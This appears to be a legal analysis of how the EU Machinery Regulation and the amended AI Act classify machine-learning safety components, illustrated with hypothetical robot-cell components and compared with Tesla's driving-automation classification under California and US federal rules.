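Under Article 6(7), which is binding, unlike a recital, uncertainty can put a category of products in Part A, the strict list. The category must present a serious risk and meet at least one of four conditions: uncertain assessment methods, a lack of harmonised standards or common specifications, recurring serious accidents, or repeated misapplication of the standards by manufacturers. If "ensuring" required proof, the same uncertainty that puts a technology in Part A would exclude its individual components.

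Article 6(7) is a limited answer to the inversion. The Commission applies it to whole categories when it amends the list, so it doesn't bring any particular component within the rules. The Commission must also consider accident data going back at least four years, which a new technology may not have. In April 2026 the Commission's contractor was still surveying manufacturers and notified bodies for a study of accidents, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Some participants argued that the Commission should balance any additions to Annex I by looking for categories to remove.

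The role reading fits the evidence best. It is consistent with the history of the phrase, the French usage, and definitions that allow for failure, and it doesn't let components avoid the rules because of uncertainty. The purpose reading comes second and gives the same answer for component B. No court can have settled the point, since the entries don't apply until January 2027, but a court is very unlikely to adopt the success reading. The choice between purpose and role is less certain, and it could determine the outcome for a product like component C.

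Even if the success reading were accepted, the consequences would be less serious than the bare argument suggests. Part B also lists "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", and that entry doesn't use the word "ensure". It covers the light curtain (component A) and would also cover the learned camera (component B) if the camera fell out of Part A. The light curtain's maker can assess its own product if recognised standards cover all the requirements. The camera's maker could do the same only with a standard that fully covers learned detectors. Participants at the April meeting raised concerns about how far existing standards cover AI, and the minutes confirm that a Part B product without full coverage has to go to a notified body. Without such a standard, the camera would need an outside check that the light curtain might not need, which is the opposite of the inversion.

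This safeguard probably doesn't cover a robot maker that builds the camera into its own machine, because the entry seems to be about devices sold separately. Most of the harm from the success reading would occur in such cases, because the maker would be left to assess an unverifiable camera alone.

### The definition of a safety component

Point 5 covers only "safety components", and Article 3(3) sets conditions for that label. A part must meet all five:

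1. It is a physical or digital component of a product under the Regulation. Software counts.
2. It is "designed or intended to fulfil a safety function".
3. Someone places it on the market independently, which roughly means selling it separately from the machine.
4. Its failure or malfunction endangers people.
5. The product can function without it, or could function with a normal component in its place.

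A component must meet both the second condition, which concerns its purpose, and the fourth, which concerns the consequences of its failure. A component whose failure could seriously injure someone is therefore outside the definition if nobody designed or intended it for protection.

The second half of the fifth condition covers components that an ordinary part could replace. Annex II lists two-hand controls, which keep an operator's hands away from a press by making the operator push two buttons at once. The press needs a way to start, but an ordinary button would do, so the two-hand control still counts as a safety component.

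The fifth condition is a serious obstacle for component D, because the robot can't run without a motion planner. D would still meet the condition if a normal component could replace it. A conventional program could probably do so if the robot repeats the same weld all day, but perhaps nothing conventional would work well enough if the robot has to pick jumbled parts out of a bin.

Most motion planners fail the second condition anyway. The UNM experts discuss a bin-picking robot whose AI works out how the arm should move. They call this a standard function, meaning one that lets the machine do its ordinary task and whose failure doesn't increase the risk, and conclude that workers need the same protection as around any other robot. But the AI in their example has no access to the arm's speed or acceleration and cannot affect its range of movement. A planner that controls the arm's speed and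 reach doesn't fit their definition, since its failure could send the arm into someone. It still doesn't have a safety function, because the Regulation's definition requires a protective measure and the planner merely creates danger when it fails.

Suppose the owner of the cell removes the light curtain and relies on the planner to steer the arm around people. The planner then performs a safety function on any reasonable interpretation, but whether Part A covers the planner may depend on who made it.

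If the robot's manufacturer developed the planner in-house, point 6 should apply. That entry refers to "embedded systems", not safety components, so the exclusion for parts that the machine needs doesn't cover it, at least on the wording. Recital 54 makes this slightly less clear because it mentions safety components that are part of an embedded system. But the term can't have its defined meaning there, because a safety component as defined is sold separately.

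If the manufacturer bought the planner from a software company, the planner may fall outside both entries. Point 5 doesn't apply if the robot can't function without the planner or a normal substitute. Point 6 covers only systems "that have not been placed independently on the market", and the software company did place this one on the market. This limit probably exists because, as recital 54 explains, a machine shouldn't need third-party certification just because it contains a safety component that already has it. The planner has never had that certification, so a court could decide that the limit doesn't apply, but it would have to add a condition that isn't in point 6.

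Unlike the inversion, this gap does not depend on verifiability, so even a planner with a complete mathematical proof of safety would fall into it. The robot's manufacturer would still have to meet the general requirements in Annex III, but could be the only one checking that it had. Under these requirements, errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space".

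### Trained, or still learning

Both Part A entries are limited to "self-evolving behaviour", and this undefined phrase is a bigger problem than "ensuring". The developer would normally freeze component B before sale. This makes no difference if the phrase covers any trained model, but if it covers only software that keeps learning in use, the frozen component falls outside Part A whatever "ensure" means.

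Austria's metal technology industry association, Metalltechnische Industrie, takes the narrow view. In *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026), a set of slides for its members, it says that fully trained AI doesn't fall under these entries, citing recital 55. That recital excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". The association's reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, since a frozen model doesn't evolve. It could add that lawmakers deliberately replaced "AI systems" with a narrower phrase.

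The French experts read the entries the other way. They take AI in the Regulation to mean an already trained model running in a machine's control system, and they argue that a model cannot train and work at the same time. That is too strong, because some systems keep learning in service, such as the driverless vehicle that Mattiuzzo and colleagues rejected. But the experts are right that most of the AI a machine builder will meet no longer learns once it is in use.

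The change of wording from "AI systems" doesn't settle much either. The proposal took its definition of AI from the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which included some hand-written, rule-based software, and the lawmakers may only have wanted to exclude that. Recital 55 fits this explanation, because it excludes software only if it cannot learn and was "programmed" to do its task. A frozen network can no longer learn, so it meets the first condition. But it is doubtful that anyone "programmed" it to detect people, since the developer trained it because nobody could write that program.

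The Regulation's safety requirements provide a better argument for the broad reading. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III forbids changes that a machine makes to its own settings or rules, "including during the learning phase", where they could lead to hazardous situations. For a camera that stops a robot, almost any change in what it recognises as a person could be hazardous. Under the narrow reading, points 5 and 6 would therefore mostly cover components that the Regulation hardly allows anyone to sell. Courts generally avoid readings that leave a provision with so little effect.

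Of the reasons given in recital 54, opacity and dependence on data are just as much a problem in a frozen network, while autonomy is arguably less of one. Freezing a model does remove a real danger, because the version in the factory stays the same as the one the maker tested. INRS argues for treating some trained models like ordinary software, because if the examples and the training method are good enough for the machine's functions, the resulting program will behave much like a conventional one. It lists continuous learning as a separate concern, but it also lists the opacity of the program and the quality of the data.

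The arguments for the broad reading are slightly stronger, but a court could reasonably adopt the narrow one based on the plain meaning of "evolving". Under the narrow reading, a manufacturer could avoid Part A by switching off learning before sale. A person-detecting camera with learning switched off would still fall under Part B if sold separately. If the manufacturer built the camera into its own robot, no notified body would be needed unless the robot was listed for another reason. The practical result would be close to the inversion, because the manufacturer alone would judge a network that it cannot fully verify.

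### The unfinished official guide

The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, and one of the five drafting groups deals with AI-based safety functions and software as a safety component. According to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running summary by the software company IBF Solutions, the drafters published four chapters on 19 October 2026, and the Commission's machinery experts endorsed them on 5 November. None of the four is about AI safety functions. The editorial group reported in October that its draft on that subject was not yet fully approved, and the company's update of 11 November did not report any change. The Commission was still aiming to publish the whole guide by the end of the year.

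A clear chapter on "self-evolving" in the guide would help manufacturers and notified bodies, who will otherwise have to guess, but it wouldn't bind a court. At the April meeting, the Commission confirmed that the guide is "purely supportive and non-binding". In a discussion about seat belts, the Commission explained that it had intended to make them mandatory on mobile machinery, but the adopted wording is ambiguous. Member state representatives warned that the guide could offer an interpretation, but that courts would follow the legal text.

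## Purpose and consequences of failure in the EU AI Act

The AI Act also uses the term "safety component", but defines it differently from the Machinery Regulation. An AI system can qualify because its provider intends it to reduce a risk, or because its failure would endanger people or property. Neither test requires evidence that the system works, so the definition doesn't lead to the inversion. The problem comes from a further condition in the Act, which for many machines depends on the entries about machine learning "ensuring safety functions".

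### Two tests joined by "or"

Article 3(14) of the AI Act, as first adopted in 2024, defined a safety component as a component of a product or AI system "which fulfils a safety function", or whose failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Either condition is enough under the AI Act, whereas the Machinery Regulation requires both a protective purpose and a dangerous failure.

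The original text didn't explain what a safety function was. The European Union's Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 kept both parts of the definition and made the component's intended purpose decisive for the first. A component now has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The provider largely controls the result of this purpose test. The second part is a failure test, which depends on what happens when the component goes wrong.

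The definition matters mainly because of Article 6(1), which makes an AI system high-risk if it meets two conditions:

- The system is "intended to be used as a safety component" of a product under one of the product safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product.
- The product has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment before sale.

Providers of high-risk systems normally have to manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other duties.

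Because the first condition uses the word "intended", the maker of component D, the learned motion planner, could admit that a failure might injure someone but argue that it never intended the planner as a safety component. If that were right, the provider's intention would decide both tests, and the failure test would have almost no effect. A better reading is that the provider only has to intend the system as a component of the product, and Article 3(14) then determines whether it is a safety component. Article 6(1b), which lawmakers added in 2026, supports this reading. Under that paragraph, AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components", with no mention of intention.

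Recital 47 of the original Act supports the same conclusion. Lawmakers wanted, according to the recital, to prevent the safety risks that a product creates because of its digital components. A motion planner can create such a risk even if it is not intended to reduce one.

### What the amendment excludes

Recital 7 of the amending regulation lists functions that do not count as safety functions: user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience, and quality control unrelated to safety. Article 6(1a) turns this list into a binding exclusion for systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of these functions. Article 6(1b) overrides the exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. In its summary of the new law, the European Parliament wrote that products with AI that only assists users or optimises performance "will not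 automatically face high-risk obligations". "Automatically" is accurate because these products can still face those obligations under the failure test in Article 6(1b).

The recital excludes systems that the provider *intends* solely for the listed functions, while the article excludes systems that are solely *used* for them. This difference matters for component C, the people-detecting system. Its maker sells it as a productivity tool, but if a factory relies on it to slow the robot near workers, it isn't used solely for productivity. Since recitals aren't binding, the article's wording should prevail.

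The Act also leaves a small gap for property damage. Suppose an AI system optimises the speed of a crane in a warehouse that nobody enters. If the system fails, the crane drops pallets but can't hurt anyone. The failure test in Article 3(14) covers danger to property, so the system looks like a safety component. But Article 6(1a) may exclude it as an optimisation tool, and Article 6(1b) may not reverse the exclusion because it mentions only "health and safety". A court could avoid this result by holding that a function is not "non-safety related" if its failure destroys property.

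### A "First" without a "Second"

Recital 7 states that lawmakers had to amend the definition and begins, "First, it is necessary to provide clarity on the concept of a 'safety function'", but it never gives a second step. The drafts suggest why, and they include a version of the definition that would have come much closer to the inversion.

That version came from the European Parliament's negotiating position of 26 March, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Under it, a safety component would make a system high-risk only if its functioning was "necessary to ensure" that the product complied with EU safety law. If component B, the camera, is the only thing that stops the robot, its functioning is clearly necessary. If a certified laser scanner also stops the robot, the camera isn't necessary, and exempting it probably does little harm.

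But a manufacturer that can't show that its camera works can't use the camera as proof that the robot complies. It would have to rely on something else, such as warning signs and training, and could then say that the camera wasn't necessary for compliance. The camera could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules partly because the manufacturer lacked evidence that it works. If the signs and training protected people less well than claimed, workers would in practice depend on a camera that those rules don't cover.

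The member states' governments did not accept this wording. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a leaked note of 17 April, proposed defining a safety function by the purpose the provider determines. Its stated aim was still "to clearly reduce the number of AI systems that are regulated as high-risk". Negotiators reached a deal in early May, and the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) sets out the agreed text.

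That text has "First, It is necessary", with a stray capital letter, as if someone had cut or moved words. Its recital also describes a safety function as one that reduces risks to "persons", although the definition mentions both persons and property. The machinery association VDMA, in its comments on an earlier proposal by the Council's presidency, quoted a definition that left out property. An earlier draft may therefore have narrowed the definition in two ways, by defining "safety function" and by dropping damage to property. When the negotiators put property back, they may have deleted the explanation of the second change and left "First" in by mistake.

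This is a guess from a few traces, and the missing step, which isn't in the law, could have been about something else, such as a limit on the failure test. Recital 7 explains only the purpose test, so a provider who reads it without the articles could easily make the mistake of thinking that its own description of the product decides how the Act treats it.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation on 19 May, less than two weeks after the deal. The guidelines aren't binding. Although they quote the definition as it stood before the amendment, they describe the purpose test in nearly the same words as the new law. They don't discuss Articles 6(1a) to 6(1c), so they are a better guide to the two tests than to the exclusions.

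The European Commission treats the AI Act's definition of a safety component as independent of those in the product laws. A component can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act even if it falls outside the Machinery Regulation's definition because the machine can't run without it.

In a table comparing the two tests, the guidelines rate the provider's control as "High" under the purpose test and "Lower" under the failure test. The main evidence for the purpose test is the provider's instructions, technical documents and promotional material. Control is lower under the failure test because the answer depends on how the system behaves and what risks it exposes people to. The evidence for that test is the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail and with what effects. The provider usually writes this analysis too, but another engineer can check it against the machine.

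The Commission gives several examples of products that fail the purpose test but may still pass the failure test:

- **A gas appliance.** An AI system optimises combustion to save energy, which is not a safety function. But if the appliance's design means that a failure could cause carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion, the system is a safety component.
- **A lift.** An AI system controls when the doors close and detects obstacles. Its provider may want only an efficient lift, but a malfunction could injure someone.
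- **A car.** A provider may offer lane assistance to make driving more pleasant, but the system could steer the car into a collision.
- **A crop sprayer.** An AI system chooses where to spray in order to save chemicals, but it could spray people nearby.

A smart thermostat usually meets neither test, because a bad temperature setting causes only discomfort or a higher bill. The Commission allows exceptions where a failure could have more serious effects. An AI system that only plans heating times around a household's habits also falls outside the definition. The combustion optimiser has the same purpose of saving energy, but it falls within the definition because it controls a flame.

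For the failure test, the Commission counts missed detections, false alarms, delays and performance drift as failures. Endangerment means an increase in hazard, for example when a system prevents a protective response or keeps a product in an unsafe state, and doesn't include purely financial loss.

The Commission adds that failure must be more than "a theoretical possibility". A manufacturer might use this to argue that its system is too reliable to need the rules, but that argument requires strong evidence of reliability, which the maker of an unverifiable camera would struggle to provide. If this qualification exempts anything, it will tend to exempt better-understood components, which is the opposite of exempting components because they cannot be verified.

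### What a disclaimer can do

The purpose test gives providers a reason to describe their products in ways that avoid the high-risk category, and the European Commission tries to limit this. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or overall presentation promote those uses. Any limits on use must be clear and consistent across all the provider's material. For example, if the maker of component C calls it a productivity tool but its sales video shows the robot slowing as a worker walks past, the video is evidence of the intended purpose.

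A disclaimer can still shift responsibility onto a customer. Suppose a lift manufacturer buys an image-recognition system meant for counting passengers and uses it to stop the doors closing on people. By changing the system's purpose, the manufacturer takes on the provider's duties. The original provider normally has to supply technical documents and explain the known ways the system fails. But under the amended Article 25, it doesn't have to if it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a supplier that never wanted this use, but the manufacturer may then have to assess the risk while knowing less about the model than the supplier does.

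### The robot cell under both tests

Component A, the conventional light curtain, isn't an AI system, so the Act doesn't apply to it. The table shows the results for the other components.

| Component | Purpose test | Failure test |
|---|---|---|
| B, a camera sold to stop the robot | Met | Met if a missed person could be hit |
| C, the same model sold for productivity | Not met, unless the sales material promotes it as protection | Met if workers depend on the slowing |
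| D, the learned motion planner | Not met, unless the provider means it to keep the arm away from people | Met if the arm could reach someone |
| E, the energy forecaster | Not met | Not met |

Component B is almost identical to one of the Commission's examples, an AI vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop to prevent injury. The purpose test covers B whether or not anyone can verify it, and even if a light curtain guards the same entrance.

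The failure test gives sensible results for C and D only if the assessor considers the whole cell. A failure of C may endanger nobody if a laser scanner stops the robot in time regardless of what C does. A failure of D may also endanger nobody if the robot works behind a locked fence. The gas appliance example also depends on the product's design, so the assessor should take into account a separate device that reliably shuts off the gas.

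This causes a practical problem for the maker of C, which may sell the software to a hundred factories without knowing which have a scanner. The European Commission refers to "reasonably foreseeable conditions of use" when discussing home appliances, and the same approach would make sense here. If it is foreseeable that some factories will rely on C to protect workers, the maker shouldn't be able to assume that all of them have a scanner.

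Component E shows a limit of the failure test. The component resembles the crop-yield forecasting systems that the Commission excludes from the definition.

### When the product needs an outside check

A component that meets one of the two tests is high-risk only if the product it belongs to also needs a third-party conformity assessment, which is the second condition in Article 6(1). This is reasonable, since product laws already require an outside check for the more dangerous or complex products, and the AI Act uses that classification instead of creating a new one.

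Many product laws let manufacturers avoid the outside check by following harmonised standards. In its guidelines, the Commission treats such products as still meeting the condition. It counts machinery in both parts of Annex I to the Machinery Regulation, including Part B, where a manufacturer that fully applies the standards can assess its own product. Recital 20 of the amending regulation supports this reading. It confirms that manufacturers keep this choice for products "in which a high-risk AI system is embedded", which only makes sense if a product that can avoid the check can contain a high-risk system. Taken alone, the words "required to undergo" could support a stricter reading, under which a product that can avoid the check isn't required to undergo it.

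The condition is harder to meet for an industrial robot, because being a robot isn't enough to put a robot arm in either part of Annex I. If the manufacturer builds component B into its own robot, the robot is listed only under the entry for machines with embedded machine learning "ensuring safety functions".

If a court held that an unproven camera doesn't "ensure" anything, the robot would no longer be on the Machinery Regulation's list, and the AI Act's second condition would no longer apply to it. Component B would then not be high-risk, even though it meets both tests in Article 3(14), which doesn't require proof. A court is unlikely to read "ensuring" that narrowly, but the list entry is also limited to "self-evolving" systems. A court could reasonably read that phrase to exclude models that stop learning before sale, in which case a camera with a frozen model would not be high-risk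 either.

The problem is smaller if the maker sells B separately, because the camera is then a product in its own right. Part B of the list includes protective devices designed to detect people, and that entry contains neither "ensuring" nor "self-evolving". If the Commission is right that Part B products count, B would be high-risk however a court interpreted those words.

Component D is excluded on any ordinary reading, not just a narrow one, because the planner normally has no protective job and so doesn't ensure a safety function. A robot with a learned planner and no other listed feature therefore doesn't need an outside check. The AI Act's failure test covers D because its failure is dangerous, but the second condition excludes it because the machine-learning entries in the Machinery Regulation cover only systems with a protective function. The exclusion doesn't depend on whether anyone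 can verify the planner.

The result also depends on the machine. Certain metal presses that workers load by hand are themselves on the list. A learned controller that could close such a press on someone's hands meets both conditions. A learned planner that could swing a robot arm into someone's head may not, although it may be just as dangerous.

### Machinery after the move to Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply directly, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, lawmakers put the corresponding duties into the product law itself. Parliament had wanted to move every law in Section A to Section B. The Council of the EU noted that its members did not support this, because the sectors would have been largely exempt from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future". It listed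 moving only some laws, such as the Machinery Regulation, as a possible concession, and the final deal moved only that regulation.

The only parts of the AI Act that now generally apply to high-risk AI in machinery are Article 6(1), the Act's final articles and a provision on real-world testing. The EU regulation that amended the Act requires the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules the Commission adopts under powers given to it by a law. These must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, or four if they extend the period.

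The move doesn't by itself lengthen the wait, because the AI Act's duties for AI in products would also have started on 2 August 2028. Machine builders will work under the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements for about 18 months before the AI-specific ones take effect. But if the Commission misses the deadline, the AI Act's requirements will not apply in the meantime.

Article 6(1) still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk, and the new requirements will apply only to those systems. The Machinery Regulation's list determines whether a robot needs an independent assessment and, through the second condition in Article 6(1), whether its AI has to meet the new requirements. If a frozen camera or a learned planner leaves the robot off the list, its maker avoids both the assessment and the AI-specific rules. The delegated acts can't correct this by themselves, because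 lawmakers have told the Commission to add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and the list is in Annex I. The Commission has a separate power to amend the list.

The list of provisions that still apply to machinery includes Article 6(1) but oddly omits the new paragraphs 6(1a) to 6(1c). Read literally, neither the exclusion for optimisation tools nor the paragraph that reverses it for dangerous ones applies to machines. This probably changes little, because the definition also contains the failure test, and applying Article 6(1) requires the definition. The omission might even close the gap for property damage. A court could also treat the new paragraphs as explaining Article 6(1) and apply them anyway.

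### The industry's case for narrowing

Manufacturers and their supporters complained mainly about the original rules' cost, double regulation and legal uncertainty. The European Parliament combined these complaints in a proposed recital, which gives no figures. Parliament argued that applying the AI Act and a product law side by side could create overlapping requirements, raise costs and put companies at a competitive disadvantage, without making anyone safer.

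Some of this criticism was justified. A connected product might need a third-party assessment only because of its effect on the radio spectrum. Under the original wording, that assessment could satisfy the second condition in Article 6(1), although it had nothing to do with safety. The new Article 6(1c) prevents this, apparently without reducing anyone's protection.

Double regulation is a real burden, but it is mainly an argument against duplicate duties, not against a broad definition. For products in Section A, the amended Act lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where the product law already gives equal or better protection. The manufacturer then avoids doing the same work twice, but its component still counts as high-risk.

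DLA Piper notes that the original Act left companies unsure when an AI function became a safety component rather than a performance feature. The new definition of a safety function helps, but a company with an optimisation tool still has to work out what happens if the tool fails. That was always the harder question, and lawmakers could have removed it only by dropping the failure test.

VDMA wanted to go further, and its first choice was to move the Machinery Regulation to Section B. It warned that a halfway solution might cause more confusion than it was worth, and it preferred to keep the original rules if lawmakers would not simplify them substantially. If machinery stayed in Section A, VDMA proposed adding to the definition that a component must be one that "is not necessary in order for that product to function" or that a normal component could replace.

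VDMA proposed the addition for consistency with the similar condition in the Machinery Regulation, which would have given manufacturers one definition to learn instead of two. But the condition suits AI as poorly in the AI Act as it does in the Machinery Regulation. If no normal component could do the same work, the addition could have excluded an AI system from the definition because the product depended on it so heavily.

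Lawmakers did not adopt VDMA's proposed addition, and it isn't entirely clear how much it would have excluded. VDMA put the new words at the end of the sentence that explains when a component fulfils a safety function. Read strictly, they limit only the purpose test, so a dangerous motion planner would still have met the failure test. But VDMA said it wanted to match the Machinery Regulation, where the condition applies to every safety component, so a manufacturer would have had a good argument that it did here too.

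The AI Act contains a similar idea in one place, Recital 55, which covers AI in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. It describes safety components of this infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in data centres. On this description, an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid might not count as a safety component because the grid cannot function without it, even though its failure could cut off power to a hospital.

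Recital 55 excludes necessary parts, and VDMA could cite it as evidence that its proposal was nothing new, but the recital concerns a separate list of high-risk uses, and Article 3(14) has no such exclusion. The same recital also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission says that this exclusion applies only to critical infrastructure, and that a cybersecurity component in an ordinary product can still meet the failure test. The exclusion for necessary parts should have the same limit.

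### The case against narrowing

*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi, Amnesty International and other groups, urged Parliament to reject the amendments. The groups accept that the failure test is an important safeguard, but they worry that the new wording gives more weight to how a provider describes its product. A company could present a system that affects workers as an optimisation or efficiency tool, even if a malfunction would have serious consequences.

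The failure test partly addresses relabelling, because a provider can't make a dangerous failure harmless by changing the system's description. But the provider makes the first assessment, and an authority may examine it only after a complaint or an accident. A company that reads recital 7, finds "performance optimisation" on the list and stops there may never analyse what happens when its system fails. Honest mistakes of this kind could be at least as common as deliberate relabelling.

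EDRi makes its strongest point in a footnote, where it argues that the narrower definition and the removal of machinery from Section A have to be read together. Each change has its own safeguards, but together they make it easier for industrial AI to fall outside the high-risk rules, especially when providers describe it as a tool for optimisation or convenience. This concern is more serious than the groups suggest, because the second condition in Article 6(1) can leave a robot's AI outside the high-risk rules even when its provider describes it honestly and everyone agrees that its failure would be dangerous.

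The groups also object that machinery law deals with physical safety and was not designed for problems such as worker surveillance or discrimination. This is only partly right, because the AI Act separately lists AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk, and the move to Section B doesn't affect that list. But Article 26 of the Act, which requires an employer to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace, no longer applies to a system that is high-risk only as a safety component of a machine. The Commission isn't required to carry that article over into the Machinery Regulation either. An employer could therefore install component B in the robot cell without any duty under the AI Act to tell the people who work there that an AI system decides when the robot stops.

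## Cars and medical software classified by what the maker claims

The Machinery Regulation's entries on machine learning don't apply until January 2027, so nobody can yet see how manufacturers behave under them. But carmakers and software companies have worked for years under rules whose scope depends on the maker's claims, much like the AI Act's purpose test. In both fields, a product can face lighter regulation because its maker says a person, not the software, is in charge.

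### The SAE levels and design intent

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels in its J3016 standard. The levels divide up the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to what happens.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
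| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system share the work | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, in limited conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, everywhere | System | System |

*AutoRally* (2018), a paper on a self-driving research vehicle, describes the step from Level 2 to Level 3 as a key distinction because a human still performs part of the driving task at Level 2. The human's part can be small. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes, changes lanes and follows a route, but Tesla classes it as Level 2 because the driver has to watch the road and step in when needed.

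According to J3016, as quoted in *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a car's automation level is "assigned, rather than measured" and reflects the manufacturer's design intent. A prototype driverless taxi that needs a safety driver to intervene every few minutes is still a Level 4 prototype, and it should not drop to Level 2 because it fails often. Classifying by design intent prevents this. The weakness is that the manufacturer is the main source of information about its own intent.

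Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used this part of the standard against Tesla. Koopman (2021) argued that if Tesla intended the feature eventually to drive without needing a human for safety, the driver in the seat was supervising an unfinished automated system. He and the law professor William Widen classified the test version as Level 3 or 4 in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (Widen and Koopman, 2021). They argued that Tesla avoided California's supervision by labeling the system Level 2, and that it broke the state's rules by letting selected customers test the system on public roads.

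Tesla can answer that it sells a finished assistance feature that needs a driver, and that any driverless product will be a different one. The same software on the same road fits both descriptions. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said the company's long-term value will depend largely on its ability to develop autonomous vehicles. His statement supports Koopman's view of the long-term goal, but it is little evidence about the version customers drive today.

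### California's definition

California requires a permit to test or deploy vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle has long included the word "capable", which causes the same problem as "ensure". If an autonomous vehicle must be capable of driving without a human watching, a prototype that still needs watching doesn't qualify, so the testing rules don't cover it. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith rejected this reading when Uber relied on a human driver in 2016 and again when Tesla did. Smith (2021) argued that the rules must cover unfinished systems that still use human drivers, because otherwise the category "testing with a driver" would be empty.

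The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised regulations on 28 April 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, and they largely adopt Smith's position. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Levels 3 to 5. A test vehicle still meets this definition when a person monitors it. The department may use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle is covered, including the manufacturer's demonstrations, other agencies' reports and the media, so a manufacturer can't settle the matter with its own description. The department added these examples to make the rule clearer, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025).

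Under the new text, carmakers can still argue that an unfinished system is not covered, because the same definition requires that the vehicle "is capable of operating" without active human control or monitoring. The definition also leaves them room by referring to J3016, where the manufacturer's intent decides the level of automation.

A company that tests or deploys an autonomous vehicle in California has to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence has to cover AI safety, among other topics. A Level 2 system, which can't drive alone, needs neither a permit nor a safety case. It gets lighter treatment because a driver is there to catch its mistakes, not because it can't be verified. A Level 2 system with a complete proof of correctness would be treated the same way.

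### The Autopilot order

California's main action against Tesla concerned its advertising. In December 2025 the DMV found that Tesla had broken state law by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly in marketing dating back to May 2021. An administrative law judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*. Tesla called the decision a "consumer protection" order in a case where "not one single customer" had reported a problem, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

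The California DMV told Tesla it could either stop using the name "Autopilot" for its driver assistance software or confirm that its cars can operate without active human monitoring. That confirmation would have described the cars in almost the same words the state uses to define an autonomous vehicle, and could have made them subject to its permit rules.

California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla kept its licences after it dropped the name "Autopilot". Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that drivers must supervise. Buyers now get a more accurate description, but the correction required no change to the cars, and it strengthened Tesla's case for classifying them as Level 2. A regulator that checks only whether a product matches its description can end up helping the maker qualify for the lighter rules.

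### Federal and UN rules

US federal law does not require cars to be approved before sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects afterwards and can seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable safety risk. In these investigations NHTSA examines what the car does on the road, so a Level 2 label gives the maker little protection. This resembles a failure-based test, except that the evidence comes from cars already in use.

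By March 2026 NHTSA had three investigations of Tesla's system open at once, according to Electrek:

- An investigation of traffic violations, such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic, began in October 2025. It covered 2.88 million vehicles and 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reprint of a Xinhua news agency report. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency told Tesla it would assess how well the system detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings.
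- An investigation of driving in poor visibility began in October 2024 with four crashes. NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026, when it covered 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.
- The third concerns how Tesla reports crashes.

These counts can't show whether the system is more dangerous than an ordinary driver, because they leave out the miles driven without incident. Not every crash is evidence against the software, either. In July 2026, National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that the driver in one fatal crash had overridden the system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Tesla says its system is far safer than human driving. In a June letter to NHTSA that cited a Reuters investigation,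 Senator Markey's office (2026) called the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading and pointed to gaps in the agency's own data. For now, nobody outside Tesla seems well placed to determine whether the system is safer than a human driver.

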